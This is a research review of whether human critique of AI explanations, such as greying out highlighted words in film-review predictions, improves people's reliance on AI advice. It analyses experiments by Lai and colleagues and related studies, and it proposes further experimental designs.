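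In both papers, the corrections came from the researchers' knowledge of the data, not from users. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) had a scientist revise a model for plant research by giving feedback on its explanations.

### Newer methods, and what they still assume

As Ross and colleagues acknowledge, changing the explanation with a gradient penalty changes the model's behaviour only if the explanation is faithful. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that gradients often are not. A model's output might change sharply between a light and a dark square but stay almost flat around the exact shades in the training images. The gradients there would be close to zero, so the penalty would be very small even though the model still depended on the square. Retraining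 would then have improved the explanation without fixing the model, which is the same problem greying has.

Their solution is to penalise the largest gradient anywhere near the training example, not just the gradient at that point:

$$\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\;\big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\,\big\|$$

The mask $m$ marks the irrelevant features, $\xi$ is a change to them of size at most $\epsilon$, and $f$ is the model. Finding the true maximum is impractical for large models, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it, for example by searching step by step for the worst nearby point.

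One of their tests used film reviews from the same source Lai and colleagues used, with a misleading clue added. Accuracy was 50% with ordinary training, 71% with the 2017 penalty and 87% with the new one. On the group of reviews where each model did worst, accuracy was 0.1%, 65% and 83%, although the last two figures varied a lot between runs. On several datasets, marking a fifth of the training examples was enough to curb the model's reliance on the misleading clue.

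A planted clue makes success easy to measure, because a model that relies on it is certain to do worse in the test. The benefits are less clear with ordinary photographs. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, tested the gradient penalty, the added copies and both together on 1,830 photographs of people, marking everything outside the person as irrelevant. In the setting that most focused the model on the person, the overlap between the highlighted area and the person rose from 0.32 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.1%. Accuracy fell in 20 of the 22 settings, and the better of the other two gained less than one percentage point. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so backgrounds that would mislead a model elsewhere may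 have been useful clues here. Still, users of such a system could get more sensible explanations but worse advice.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that highlights can't show that something is missing from an image and may not reveal that a model depends on an object's size. One of their datasets contains microscope images of ovarian follicles. A follicle's stage of development depends on its layers of cells, but mature follicles also tend to be larger. A model that judges the stage by size could still highlight the follicle, and a user would have no reason to object.

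Their method therefore shows people altered images instead of highlights. The system changes an image until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher says whether the feature that matters has changed too. If only the size of the follicle has changed, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. This raised accuracy on the follicles, averaged over the four combinations of size and stage, from 65.9% to 83.9%. The method also improved a large pretrained model for medical images, but by less, from 70.6% to 75.2% in the better of two set-ups.

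*Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) notes a related limit, that several correction methods work only if the misleading feature is an explicit input to the model. If a system for grading spoken English favours long answers, for example, a user has no single word to reject. Other researchers use no human critique. *GRIT* (2026) addresses models that reason about images containing text and sometimes reach the right answer from the wrong part of the image. It uses the model's own attention patterns to find the badly grounded steps and stops training from reinforcing them.

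Methods that do rely on human critique need it to be accurate, and Pesenti and colleagues note that most research in this area has focused on algorithms rather than people. Satriani and colleagues simulated their users with exact outlines of each person. Bender and colleagues mostly used a second model, trained on data without the false clue, as the teacher. When they compared teachers on one simple set of images, a human improved the original model, though less than the second model did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the original model to guessing. Real users fall between these extremes, and the boxes people moved on the hard blurred photographs were much less precise than the exact outlines in Satriani and colleagues' simulation.

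## Reasons critique might help or fail

In the film-review system, critique doesn't change the AI's advice, so it can improve decisions only by helping people judge that advice better. Researchers have several theories of how this could happen, and there are also reasons to expect it to fail. Most of these theories and reasons lead to different predictions, which experiments could test.

### Comparing the AI's reasons with one's own

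A highlight reveals an error only to someone who already has a view of what should matter, as Chen, Feng and colleagues argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022). LIME and similar methods derive their explanations from the model alone, and the model's prediction is already its best guess at the answer. In symbols, if $X$ is the input, $g$ the model, $E$ the explanation and $Y$ the true answer, then

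$$E \perp Y \mid X, g$$

which means that once we know the input and the model, the explanation carries no further information about the true answer. Any such information has to come from the reader.

Their example is an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the AI highlights "basketball" in a text it labels as sport, the alien learns that the AI associates this string of letters with sport, but can't tell whether the AI is right. A person who knows the language can ask whether the word should affect the label (its relevance) and whether it points towards the right answer (its mechanism).

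These judgments can also be mistaken. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a real clue that a review was fake, partly because people who invent a hotel stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A model trained to spot the fakes treated the word as an important sign, which looks like an error without that explanation.

In critique, users say what they think matters, and the revised explanation then shows their view next to the AI's. Lai and colleagues suggest that grey words may provide the contrast that Chen, Feng and colleagues describe. In own critique, where the revision rests on the user's own judgments, the grey words add little to what the user already believes, though they save the user from applying those beliefs to every review. Panel critique uses the judgments of a group of similar people, which adds knowledge from outside both the model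 and the user. The contrast argument therefore gives a somewhat stronger reason to expect panel critique to help than own critique. If the argument is correct, greying the words people reject should also work better than greying the same number at random.

Chen, Feng and colleagues tested how people's own views affect their use of AI advice. Their 242 participants judged from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. The researchers invented the profiles, the AI's advice and the highlights. Some participants saw the two features labeled "A" and "B" instead of by name. They agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for participants who saw the real names. This shows that people follow advice more when they can't assess it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the highlights, because the real names also helped people judge the answer directly.

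A second comparison kept the advice the same and changed which feature the AI highlighted. For example, the AI predicted a high income for someone in their twenties with a master's degree, and highlighted either education or age. Among the 70 people who thought that education mattered more than age and that income rose with both, agreement with the advice was 90.71% when the highlight fitted these beliefs and 83.57% when it didn't (p = .017).

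An implausible highlight reduced agreement with the advice by only about seven percentage points. When the advice went against what the person's education suggested, agreement was 25% or less, so people seem to have judged mainly by the AI's answer. Because the profiles were invented, the experiment can't show whether people's doubts were justified.

### How people come to override advice

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to talk through their decisions as they made them. Half predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half read a biography and picked the person's profession from five options. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone and then saw the same cases with AI advice, which was right in 10 of them.

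Eight of the 16 came with LIME scores, shown as a bar chart for income and as coloured words for biographies. The other eight came with two similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

| Accuracy | Person alone | Advice with feature scores | Advice with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

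People overrode the AI for three main reasons. Some already had a strong view of the answer, such as the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn good money. Some disagreed with a feature in the explanation. Others saw signs that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case, most clearly when it had been wrong about both similar cases.

Critique should mainly strengthen disagreement about features, but such disagreement often didn't stop people from following wrong advice. In 31 cases across the two tasks, someone who had been right alone received wrong advice with feature scores, and in 18 of them the person followed it. Eight of the 18 admitted to having little idea of the answer and deferred to the AI, six found the explanation agreeable, and four disagreed with the explanation but followed the advice anyway.

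In six of 95 cases where both the person and the AI were right, the person switched to a wrong answer after seeing feature scores, usually because they disagreed with a detail. One participant objected that the weight for occupation was "not high enough". This never happened in the 88 comparable cases where people saw similar examples instead. Encouraging people to find fault with highlights could therefore lead them to reject good advice over details.

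Chen, Liao and colleagues think feature scores failed partly because they disrupted people's own judgment. The colours lay on top of the biography, and one participant described the approach as "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. Another said the highlights made them think less, even when the highlighted words were uninformative. Greying might reduce this problem, but the remaining colours could still distract people from the text.

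Similar cases probably worked better partly because they came with true answers, which give information about the task that the model alone can't provide. This fits the argument of Chen, Feng and colleagues. But the experiment was small and had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so the accuracy figures are only suggestive.

### Making wrong advice easier to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) attributes over-reliance to the effort of checking. People decide whether to work through a case or simply accept the AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. An explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

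Five studies with 731 people tested this. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, right 80% of the time, recommended an exit, and some participants also saw the path it had supposedly taken. When the advice was wrong, this path went through a wall.

In the first study, showing the path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. People who received the same path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", over-relied more than people who saw it drawn on the maze. In an exploratory comparison, people with written directions did no better than people who had no explanation.

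Two further results fit the theory. In a version that showed the path in blue after the wall, none of the 15 participants followed wrong advice. In another study, raising the reward for a correct answer from $0.01 to $0.50 also reduced over-reliance.

Greying leaves fewer coloured words to examine, so it could make checking an explanation easier. But easier checking can add little in the film-review task. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, points out that people can judge a film review themselves as easily as they can check an explanation. If critique helps by reducing the effort of checking, it should help more with long or difficult documents than with short reviews. A large benefit on easy reviews would suggest that critique helped for some other reason.

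Vasconcelos and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to explanations that highlight words or image patches. A maze path shows every step to the exit, whereas highlighted words show only some of what influenced a prediction. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) still uses the theory, stating that explanations prevent blind acceptance when they make checking easier or more worthwhile.

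### Can critiqued highlights verify an answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's advice. For example, a path through a maze lets a person check whether the AI's chosen exit is reachable.

Highlights can help a reader check an AI's answer in some tasks. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that he was born in Ulm settles the question. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that wrongly labels the review positive can highlight the praise, and the reader can't discover the error from the highlighted words alone.

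To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier research. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but showing only the AI's advice and its confidence also produced a gain, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, which makes it weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

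Critiqued highlights in the film-review task do not meet this standard. Greying can expose a bad reason, but Fok and Weld point out that an AI is often wrong for a plausible reason, which leaves nothing obvious to object to. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who rejects its advice because of the explanation then makes a mistake.

Critiquing image regions may come closer to verifying the AI's answer. In the blurred-face experiments, seeing a face inside the AI's box confirmed that the photograph contained one, but an empty box would not rule out a face elsewhere. Similarly, in a maze, a proposed path that goes through a wall doesn't rule out a valid path to the same exit.

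Critique might still lead to verification indirectly, by making people read the reviews more carefully. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes methods that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves from methods that help them understand the AI and its reliability. Critique seems to be the second kind of method, but it could also lead people to consider the evidence. Researchers could test this by asking people to critique highlights and then showing them unrevised highlights. If over-reliance still fell, the greying could not be the cause.

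Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which counts following wrong AI advice as over-reliance. They would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is more likely than the person to be right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, for example, following the AI seems sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

People in the film-review experiments saw wrong advice far more often than the model would normally give it, so someone who expected the usual accuracy could have had good reason to follow wrong advice, even though this counted as over-reliance. The two error rates together still show whether critique helps people separate right advice from wrong.

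### Understanding what one has helped to write

People tend to remember material they have produced better than material they have only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. By analogy, someone who helps write an explanation may understand it better than someone who only reads it, and so may use it better. This argument best fits designs such as *Editable XAI* (2026), in which both the person and the AI can edit the explanation.

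This argument is less convincing for the film-review system. Users produce little by pressing "Agree" or "Disagree", and their answers express their own views of film reviews. Knowing those views well doesn't tell them when BERT will make a mistake. Lai and colleagues found that people who saw highlights revised through panel critique also reported understanding the AI better, although they had contributed nothing to the revision, so people can feel they understand the AI better without actively producing anything.

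A fair test would have two groups practise on the same reviews but ask only one group to critique the highlights. Both groups would then see the same highlights, revised using those critiques. If the group that gave the critiques made better decisions, this would support the argument. Without the shared practice, the difference might come from familiarity with the task.

### When users know too little or believe the wrong things

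The contrast argument only works if the person giving the critique knows which features matter. Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether greying would reduce over-reliance if that person knew little about the task, and they suggest asking domain experts instead.

People with little knowledge of the task may need a different kind of help. In the think-aloud study, the five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% when they saw similar cases. Unlike highlighted words, these cases showed where the AI had gone wrong before. Chen, Liao and colleagues suggest that this helped because seeing past errors requires little knowledge of the task.

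Critique therefore has a fairly narrow range of use. People who can easily reach the right answer alone have little need for it, and people who don't know which features matter will give poor critiques. It should help most when people can recognise the relevant features but still find the decision difficult, as when a doctor might know where to look on a scan without being sure of the diagnosis. If so, the benefit should increase with the critic's knowledge, and highlights revised by an expert panel should work better than those revised by novices.

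Critique could also do harm by fitting explanations to what users already believe. Removing words that a user finds irrelevant can make an explanation look more sensible whether the advice is right or wrong. In the income experiment, people were more likely to accept the same advice when the highlighted feature matched their beliefs. Fok and Weld warn that explanations that fit people's intuitions may reinforce confirmation bias, and that people may explain away those that don't fit. Chen and colleagues' study of tutors describes earlier work in which most people tried to reconcile a flawed explanation with a correct AI decision instead of doubting the decision.

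Greying out words made the film-review highlights less supportive of wrong advice on average, so the harm isn't inevitable. But if explanations fitted to people's beliefs mislead them, over-reliance should rise on the reviews where greying removed words that supported the right answer, even if it falls overall.

### Whether a critique still applies in later cases

The film-review system treats a word the same way in every review, so it works only if the critiques a user makes on the practice reviews still hold for new ones.

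Comments in the think-aloud study suggest that people often judge features in combination. One participant thought self-employment might matter less for someone in a skilled trade. Another inferred a person's career stage from age, education and occupation, then objected that the AI gave age too little weight. A system would misrepresent these judgments if it reduced them to general statements that "self-employed" is irrelevant or "age" is relevant. Several participants also gave the same label different meanings, for instance by imagining a particular kind of engineer before deciding how much that occupation should count.

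Researchers could measure how well critiques transfer by asking people to critique some later cases too and comparing their critiques with the system's predictions. If the two rarely matched, the system would be greying words that the user considered relevant. Letting people critique the explanation of the current case would avoid this problem but add work to every decision.

### The cost of effort and the appeal of control

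Users who critique the practice reviews give about 100 answers before their first real decision. Lai and colleagues found that people who gave their own input rated the task as more mentally demanding than those who did not. There was no such difference in the panel experiment, where users gave no critiques.

If this effort leaves people with less attention for the advice, over-reliance should rise as the session goes on, and more so with own critique than with panel critique. Fok and Weld similarly object that interactive explanations often take more time and effort and can reinforce existing biases. But more attention might not solve the problem. Participants in the think-aloud study were engaged enough to describe their reasoning, yet feature scores still made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

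Giving a critique may also make people feel better about a system without helping them use it. In the film-review experiments, ratings of the AI's usefulness rose when people gave their own input, but not when a panel had given it. Lai and colleagues attribute this to users' sense of control over the AI's output.

Such ratings can be a poor guide to what helps. Of the 11 people in the think-aloud study who preferred feature scores, seven made better decisions when shown similar cases. Researchers could isolate the effect of control by collecting critiques from two groups and using only one group's critiques to revise the highlights. If both groups became equally confident, and neither got better at telling right advice from wrong, having a say would explain the added confidence.

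## Film-review experiments with critiqued highlights

Lai and colleagues ran two experiments with their film-review system. In one, the greying followed each user's own input, and in the other it followed a panel's critiques. Decisions improved only in the panel experiment, and only on one of its two sets of reviews. Users in that experiment did no critiquing themselves.

### Own input on twenty fixed reviews

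The own-input experiment had 118 participants, all living in the United States with English as their first language, in three groups of about 40. The control group went straight to the main task and saw LIME's original highlights. The critique and open-ended groups first gave their input on the ten practice reviews, then saw highlights greyed to match that input.

In the main task, Lai and colleagues had everyone judge the same 20 reviews to reduce random variation. Half were positive and half negative, and BERT was right about ten of the 20.

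The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.09), in how often they agreed with the AI (p = 0.06) or in over-reliance (p = 0.06). The test checks for any difference among the three groups, and the group that stood apart was the open-ended one, which had the lowest accuracy and the highest over-reliance. The p-values close to 0.05 are therefore not signs of a benefit that a larger sample would have confirmed. The experiment found no effect of own critique on decisions, though with 40 people per group it could have missed a moderate one.

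### Errors on two reviews

Lai and colleagues counted the errors on each review and found that most came from two of the 20. Greying reduced the errors on those two reviews, whether it followed critiques or typed words. But errors on other reviews rose, especially in the open-ended group. They concluded that their 20 reviews, which had seemed representative to them, had distorted the results.

The comparison between groups is fair because all three saw the same reviews, including the same two hard ones. But the result may not hold for other reviews, and an unlucky selection could hide a real benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that greying cuts the error rate on hard reviews from 80% to 60% and raises it on easy ones from 5% to 7.5%. With two hard reviews and 18 easy ones, the average person makes about 2.5 errors with or without greying. With six hard reviews and 14 easy ones, greying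 reduces errors from 5.5 to about 4.7.

This diagnosis is incomplete because it doesn't explain why greying would cause errors on the easier reviews. Lai and colleagues have a good explanation for the open-ended group, whose short, mostly positive word lists led the system to grey out useful words, but not for the critique group. They also noticed the clustering only after seeing the results, so the idea needed a new test.

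### Panel critique on random reviews

The panel experiment had 161 participants in four groups of about 40, and none of them gave input. Two groups judged the same 20 reviews as before. In the other two, each person got a different random selection, again with ten right and ten wrong predictions. In each pair, one group saw the original highlights and the other saw highlights greyed by majority vote of the earlier critique group.

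The results on random reviews were as follows.

| | Original highlights | Greyed highlights | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% | +7.2 |
| Overall agreement with the AI | 69.0% | 63.3% | −5.7 |
| Over-reliance | 44.4% | 31.5% | −12.9 |
| Right advice followed (derived) | 93.6% | 95.1% | +1.5 |

The first three differences are significant at p < 0.05, but they aren't independent evidence because all three depend on how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

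Lai and colleagues give no figure for right advice, but it follows from the others. Since half the advice was right, the formula that links accuracy to under-reliance ($U$) and over-reliance ($O$) rearranges to

$$1-U = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - (1-O).$$

For the original highlights this is 2 × 0.746 − 0.556 = 0.936, and for the greyed ones 2 × 0.818 − 0.685 = 0.951. The reported agreement rates confirm both figures, since the average of 93.6% and 44.4% is 69.0%, and the average of 95.1% and 31.5% is 63.3%.

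Out of ten pieces of wrong advice, people followed about 4.4 with the original highlights and 3.2 with the greyed ones. Out of ten pieces of right advice, they followed about 9.4 and 9.5 respectively. About nine-tenths of the gain in accuracy came from rejecting wrong advice. If greying had simply made people more suspicious of the AI, they would have rejected more right advice too. The greyed highlights therefore improved appropriate reliance, and this is the best result for critiqued highlights in either experiment.

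On the fixed reviews, greying again had no significant effect on accuracy, agreement or over-reliance, and the trend was slightly unfavourable. The panel's answers and the greying method were the same as on the random reviews, so the reviews are the obvious explanation for the different result.

The random reviews deserve more weight. BERT was 85.2% accurate on 500 test reviews, so it got 74 wrong. The fixed set includes only ten of those errors, while 40 people with ten randomly chosen errors each would see each of the 74 about five times on average. But a significant gain on one set and no significant gain on the other doesn't prove that the effects differ, because Lai and colleagues tested each effect separately and don't report a direct comparison. Taking the fixed reviews into account lowers the expected gain to somewhat less than 7.2 points.

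### Why greying might have worked

On random reviews where the AI was wrong, greying raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. It hardly changed that share where the AI was right. Lai and colleagues suggest that the increase helped people notice wrong advice. This pattern would also explain why people treated correct advice almost the same as before.

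However, the share also rose on the fixed reviews where the AI was wrong, and decisions there didn't improve, so a better balance of highlights is not enough on its own. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the content of the review and of the highlighted words may matter more. A closer test would check whether over-reliance decreased most on the reviews where greying changed the balance most. The data from the random reviews might already be enough for this test.

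The effect might also have little to do with which words were greyed. No group saw the same number of words greyed at random, so the experiment can't separate the value of the panel's judgments from the value of a less cluttered page. Evidence from another task suggests that a random comparison matters. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Compared with no explanation, LIME highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and highlights on randomly chosen words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, so most of the benefit may have come from having highlights at all.

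A less cluttered page could lead people to read the review more closely. If so, it didn't take them longer, since people with greyed highlights spent about as long on the task as people with the original ones (p = 0.76).

### Would people do better with no highlights?

Neither film-review experiment had a group that saw the AI's advice without highlights or a group that worked without the AI. Greyed highlights did better than the original ones on random reviews, but the original ones may have been easy to improve on.

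Explanations seem to add very little when people judge whether a product review is positive. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with beer and book reviews, in which the comparison group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Four kinds of explanation changed people's accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points.

They also calculated how much the explanations could have helped. They imagined an ideal decision-maker who knows only what a person decided without an explanation and how often such decisions have been right in past cases. They then measured how much this decision-maker improved when also given the explanation. For nearly every kind of explanation, the improvement was close to zero, so the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. By the same measure, explanations had more room to help in the fake-review task, where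 people did poorly on their own.

Against that background, a gain of seven points from turning some words grey is surprisingly large. One possible reason is that the original highlights misled people. In a review that BERT misclassified, nearly two-thirds of the highlighted words supported the wrong answer, and many were words like "this" and "was" that should not have been highlighted. If the highlights did mislead people, greying some of them would undo part of the harm, but removing them all might undo more, which would make the critique unnecessary for the film-review system.

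Greying may also have helped people do better than they would have with the advice alone. Chen, Feng and colleagues' argument about contrast implies that seeing which words other people reject helps a reader spot the AI's errors. Comparing the results with those of a group given only the advice would show which interpretation is right.

### Effort and opinions of the AI

After the main task, participants in both experiments rated their workload and the AI on five-point scales. The table shows these ratings alongside the decision results.

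| | Own input, fixed reviews | Panel critique, random reviews | Panel critique, fixed reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant effect | Higher | No significant effect |
| Over-reliance | No significant effect | Lower | No significant effect |
| Time on the main task | Slightly shorter (p = 0.06) | No effect | No effect |
| Mental demand | Higher | No effect | No effect |
| Usefulness of the AI | Higher | No effect | No effect |
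| Understanding of the AI | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The two groups that gave input found the task more demanding, but they didn't feel less successful or more stressed, so the added demand probably came just from the extra work of going through ten practice reviews.

The same two groups rated the AI higher on helpfulness, on making the task easier and on how comfortable they would feel using it to choose films. The open-ended group gave these higher ratings even though its members tended to make the most mistakes.

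Understanding was the only rating that rose in every comparison, although the result was borderline for the open-ended group (p = 0.05). Lai and colleagues measured it with one statement, "I feel I had a good understanding of how the AI makes predictions". On the fixed reviews, people who saw panel-greyed highlights agreed with it more, yet they were no better at telling when the AI was wrong. The rating may reflect how sensible the highlights looked. Nobody tested whether these people could predict what BERT would do, which would be a better measure of understanding.

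Lai and colleagues attribute the slightly faster work to familiarity with the task. They attribute the higher usefulness ratings to a sense of control, but familiarity could also explain those. People who gave input had already worked through ten reviews before the main task, while the control group had not. An AI may well seem more helpful to someone who has had time to get used to it.

### The gain at a realistic error rate

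With BERT's real error rate of 14.8% instead of the experiment's 50%, greying would have fewer errors to prevent. Suppose people would follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the panel experiment. Their accuracy with BERT's normal mix of right and wrong advice would then be

$$\text{original: } 0.852 \times 0.936 + 0.148 \times 0.556 \approx 0.880$$

$$\text{greyed: } 0.852 \times 0.951 + 0.148 \times 0.685 \approx 0.912$$

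The gain shrinks from 7.2 percentage points to about 3.2, and even this may be too high. Only 1.9 of those points come from the fall in over-reliance. The other 1.3 come from a 1.5-point rise in how often people followed right advice. Lai and colleagues didn't test that rise separately, and a difference that small between groups of 40 could easily be due to chance. Without that rise, greying would add about two correct decisions per hundred reviews.

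The model also matters, because Lai and colleagues weakened BERT on purpose. They note that when they published in 2023, the best sentiment models were right almost 95% of the time. We can repeat the same calculation for an AI that accurate.

| Share of advice that is right | AI alone | Person with original highlights | Person with greyed highlights | Gain from greying (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
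| 50% (as in the experiment) | 50% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 7.2 |
| 85.2% (BERT's real accuracy) | 85.2% | 88.0% | 91.2% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 95% | 91.7% | 93.8% | 2.1 |

With a 95% accurate AI, people would do worse than the AI alone, with or without greying. They would still catch many of its errors, but they would also reject some of its right advice, and right advice would be 19 times as common. Letting a person overrule the AI raises accuracy only if

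$$(1-a)(1-O) > aU,$$

where $a$ is again the share of right advice. The left side counts the errors the person catches and the right side counts the good advice the person rejects. With the original highlights, the person adds something as long as the AI is right less than about 90% of the time. With greyed highlights, the limit rises to about 93%. Greying therefore widens the range in which a human check is worthwhile, but not far enough to reach the best film-review models of 2023, let alone those of 2026.

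These figures all assume that people behave the same way when the AI's accuracy changes, which is doubtful. Someone who sees the AI fail on half the reviews will probably become wary of it. With an AI that is usually right, people might follow wrong advice more often, which would give greying more errors to prevent. They might also stop looking at the highlights, which would leave greying with little effect. A stronger model would also make different mistakes, and would probably rely less on words like "this" and "was", which are the easiest for a panel to reject.

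### Separating critique from revised highlights

The improvement on random reviews came from seeing highlights revised using a panel's critiques. The people making the decisions didn't critique the highlights themselves. Lai and colleagues never tested the effect of having them do so on random reviews, so it could be larger than the effect of the panel's critiques, smaller or zero.

There is some reason to expect it to be smaller, because a majority vote removes many individual mistakes that would remain in one user's answers. If each of 40 people judged a given word correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But a vote doesn't remove mistakes that most people share, such as rejecting words that go against a review's overall verdict, so the panel's real advantage is smaller than this calculation suggests.

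On the other hand, critiquing could help in ways that a panel can't. The instructions in the own-input experiment told the critique group that it would be especially useful to point out wrong words that had led to a wrong prediction. Looking for such words might make people more alert to errors later, whatever the highlights look like.

An experiment could separate these effects by crossing two choices, whether people critique and which highlights they see afterwards.

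| | Original highlights | Highlights greyed by a panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Read ten practice reviews without critiquing** | Neither | Revised highlights only |
| **Critique the same ten practice reviews** | Critique only | Both |

Comparing the two groups in the top row would show the effect of revised highlights without critique, as in the panel experiment. Comparing the two groups in the left column would show the effect of critiquing when the highlights stay the same, which neither film-review experiment measured. The group that critiques highlights and also sees revised ones would show whether people benefit more from revised highlights after critiquing some themselves.

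The panel has to supply the greying in both groups on the right, because people who haven't critiqued anything have given the system no answers to use. A fifth group could critique the reviews and then see highlights greyed according to their own answers. Comparing it with the group that critiqued and saw the panel's greying would show whether greying based on a person's own answers helps more than greying based on a majority vote. Adding groups that see randomly greyed words or plain advice would answer the other open questions, and every group should judge randomly chosen reviews.

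Such an experiment would need many more people. To test whether critiquing changes the benefit of revised highlights by half the size of the effect in the panel experiment, with the same sensitivity, researchers would need about eight times as many people per group, or roughly 320 instead of 40. Looking for an effect half as large quadruples the number needed, and comparing two differences instead of two averages doubles it again because it doubles the statistical variance.

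Research on trust already includes designs of this kind. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan's (2020) *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* separated giving feedback from what happens to the system afterwards. Some of the 153 participants corrected boxes around faces in photographs, while others only said whether the boxes were right. The system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed constant on a preset schedule, regardless of the feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues' later experiments also varied whether people believed that the system was learning from them. But these experiments mainly measured trust and perceived accuracy, so they don't show whether critiquing helps people decide when to follow advice.

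### Follow-up research since 2023

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of either film-review experiment or to have run the crossed design with decisions as the outcome. The evidence that highlights greyed out by a panel improve decisions therefore comes from two groups of about 40 people, one task and one weak model.

The closest follow-up is by Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Like the greying system, theirs changes the displayed explanation and leaves the AI's advice alone. Nobody critiques anything, however. The changes come from a model of how people respond to explanations, and the method has three steps:

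1. Collect decisions from people who see AI advice with feature scores, and train a small neural network to predict those decisions.
2. Choose a target decision for each new case. To help people, Li and Yin used the output of a method that combines the AI's advice with decisions people made alone, which was generally more accurate than either.
3. Start from random feature scores and adjust them until the network predicts that a person who sees them will make the target decision. The scores must still add up in favour of the AI's advice.

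They tested this on four tasks: predicting someone's income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, spotting bias in a text and spotting toxic content. Between 46 and 84 people per task saw the adjusted scores, and others saw ordinary scores from LIME or from SHAP, a similar method. The adjusted scores significantly improved accuracy on the first three tasks but not on toxic content, where people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

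This supports the general idea behind the panel result, that changing the display can improve decisions while the advice stays the same. It also weakens the idea that the improvement must come from understanding the AI. People made better decisions with the adjusted scores, even though the scores began as random numbers and Li and Yin never consulted the AI model to produce them. Apart from their overall direction, the scores therefore contained no information about how the AI had reached its answer.

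The same method can do harm. When Li and Yin chose target decisions that discriminated by sex, race or political leaning, people's decisions became significantly less fair on the same three tasks, and the result for toxic content was borderline. People didn't notice the manipulation, and they rated the manipulated explanations as just as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the real ones.

That is especially concerning for panel critique, because users don't see who was on the panel or how its members answered. Lai and colleagues ask how to stop developers from deliberately misrepresenting a panel's views. If people can't detect invented feature scores, they are unlikely to notice that someone has greyed out the wrong words.

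## Experiments in which edits change the AI's prediction or rules

In the film-review experiments, critiques changed only how the system displayed its advice. Other systems let people edit what the model uses to make a prediction, which may change the answer. Users can then test the advice by making an edit and seeing whether the answer changes. But an answer that stays the same may look more trustworthy than it is.

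### Choosing which parts of a photograph the AI uses

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested edits of this kind with a classifier that identifies bird species. Given a new photograph, the classifier finds the 50 most similar training photographs. It then divides the new photograph into a seven-by-seven grid of patches and predicts a species from how closely these match the corresponding patches in the 50 photographs. To explain its prediction, it shows five training photographs of the predicted species and marks the patches that match best.

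Some users saw only this static explanation. Others could also choose which patches the classifier should use, see a new prediction and explanation, and try again as often as they liked. In one example, the classifier predicted "Summer Tanager" from patches covering only the bird's body. When the selection also included the beak, the prediction changed to the correct answer, "Cardinal". Users still had to accept or reject the original prediction, so the correct response here was to reject "Summer Tanager".

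Eighteen machine-learning experts, mostly master's and PhD students, made 1,400 decisions in sets of 20. The classifier had misidentified half of the 600 photographs in the pool, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. People with the editable version saw an average of 1.93 new predictions per photograph.

| | Static explanation | Editable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.68% | 73.57% |
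| Accuracy when the AI was right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |
| Over-reliance (derived) | 39.87% | 40.61% |

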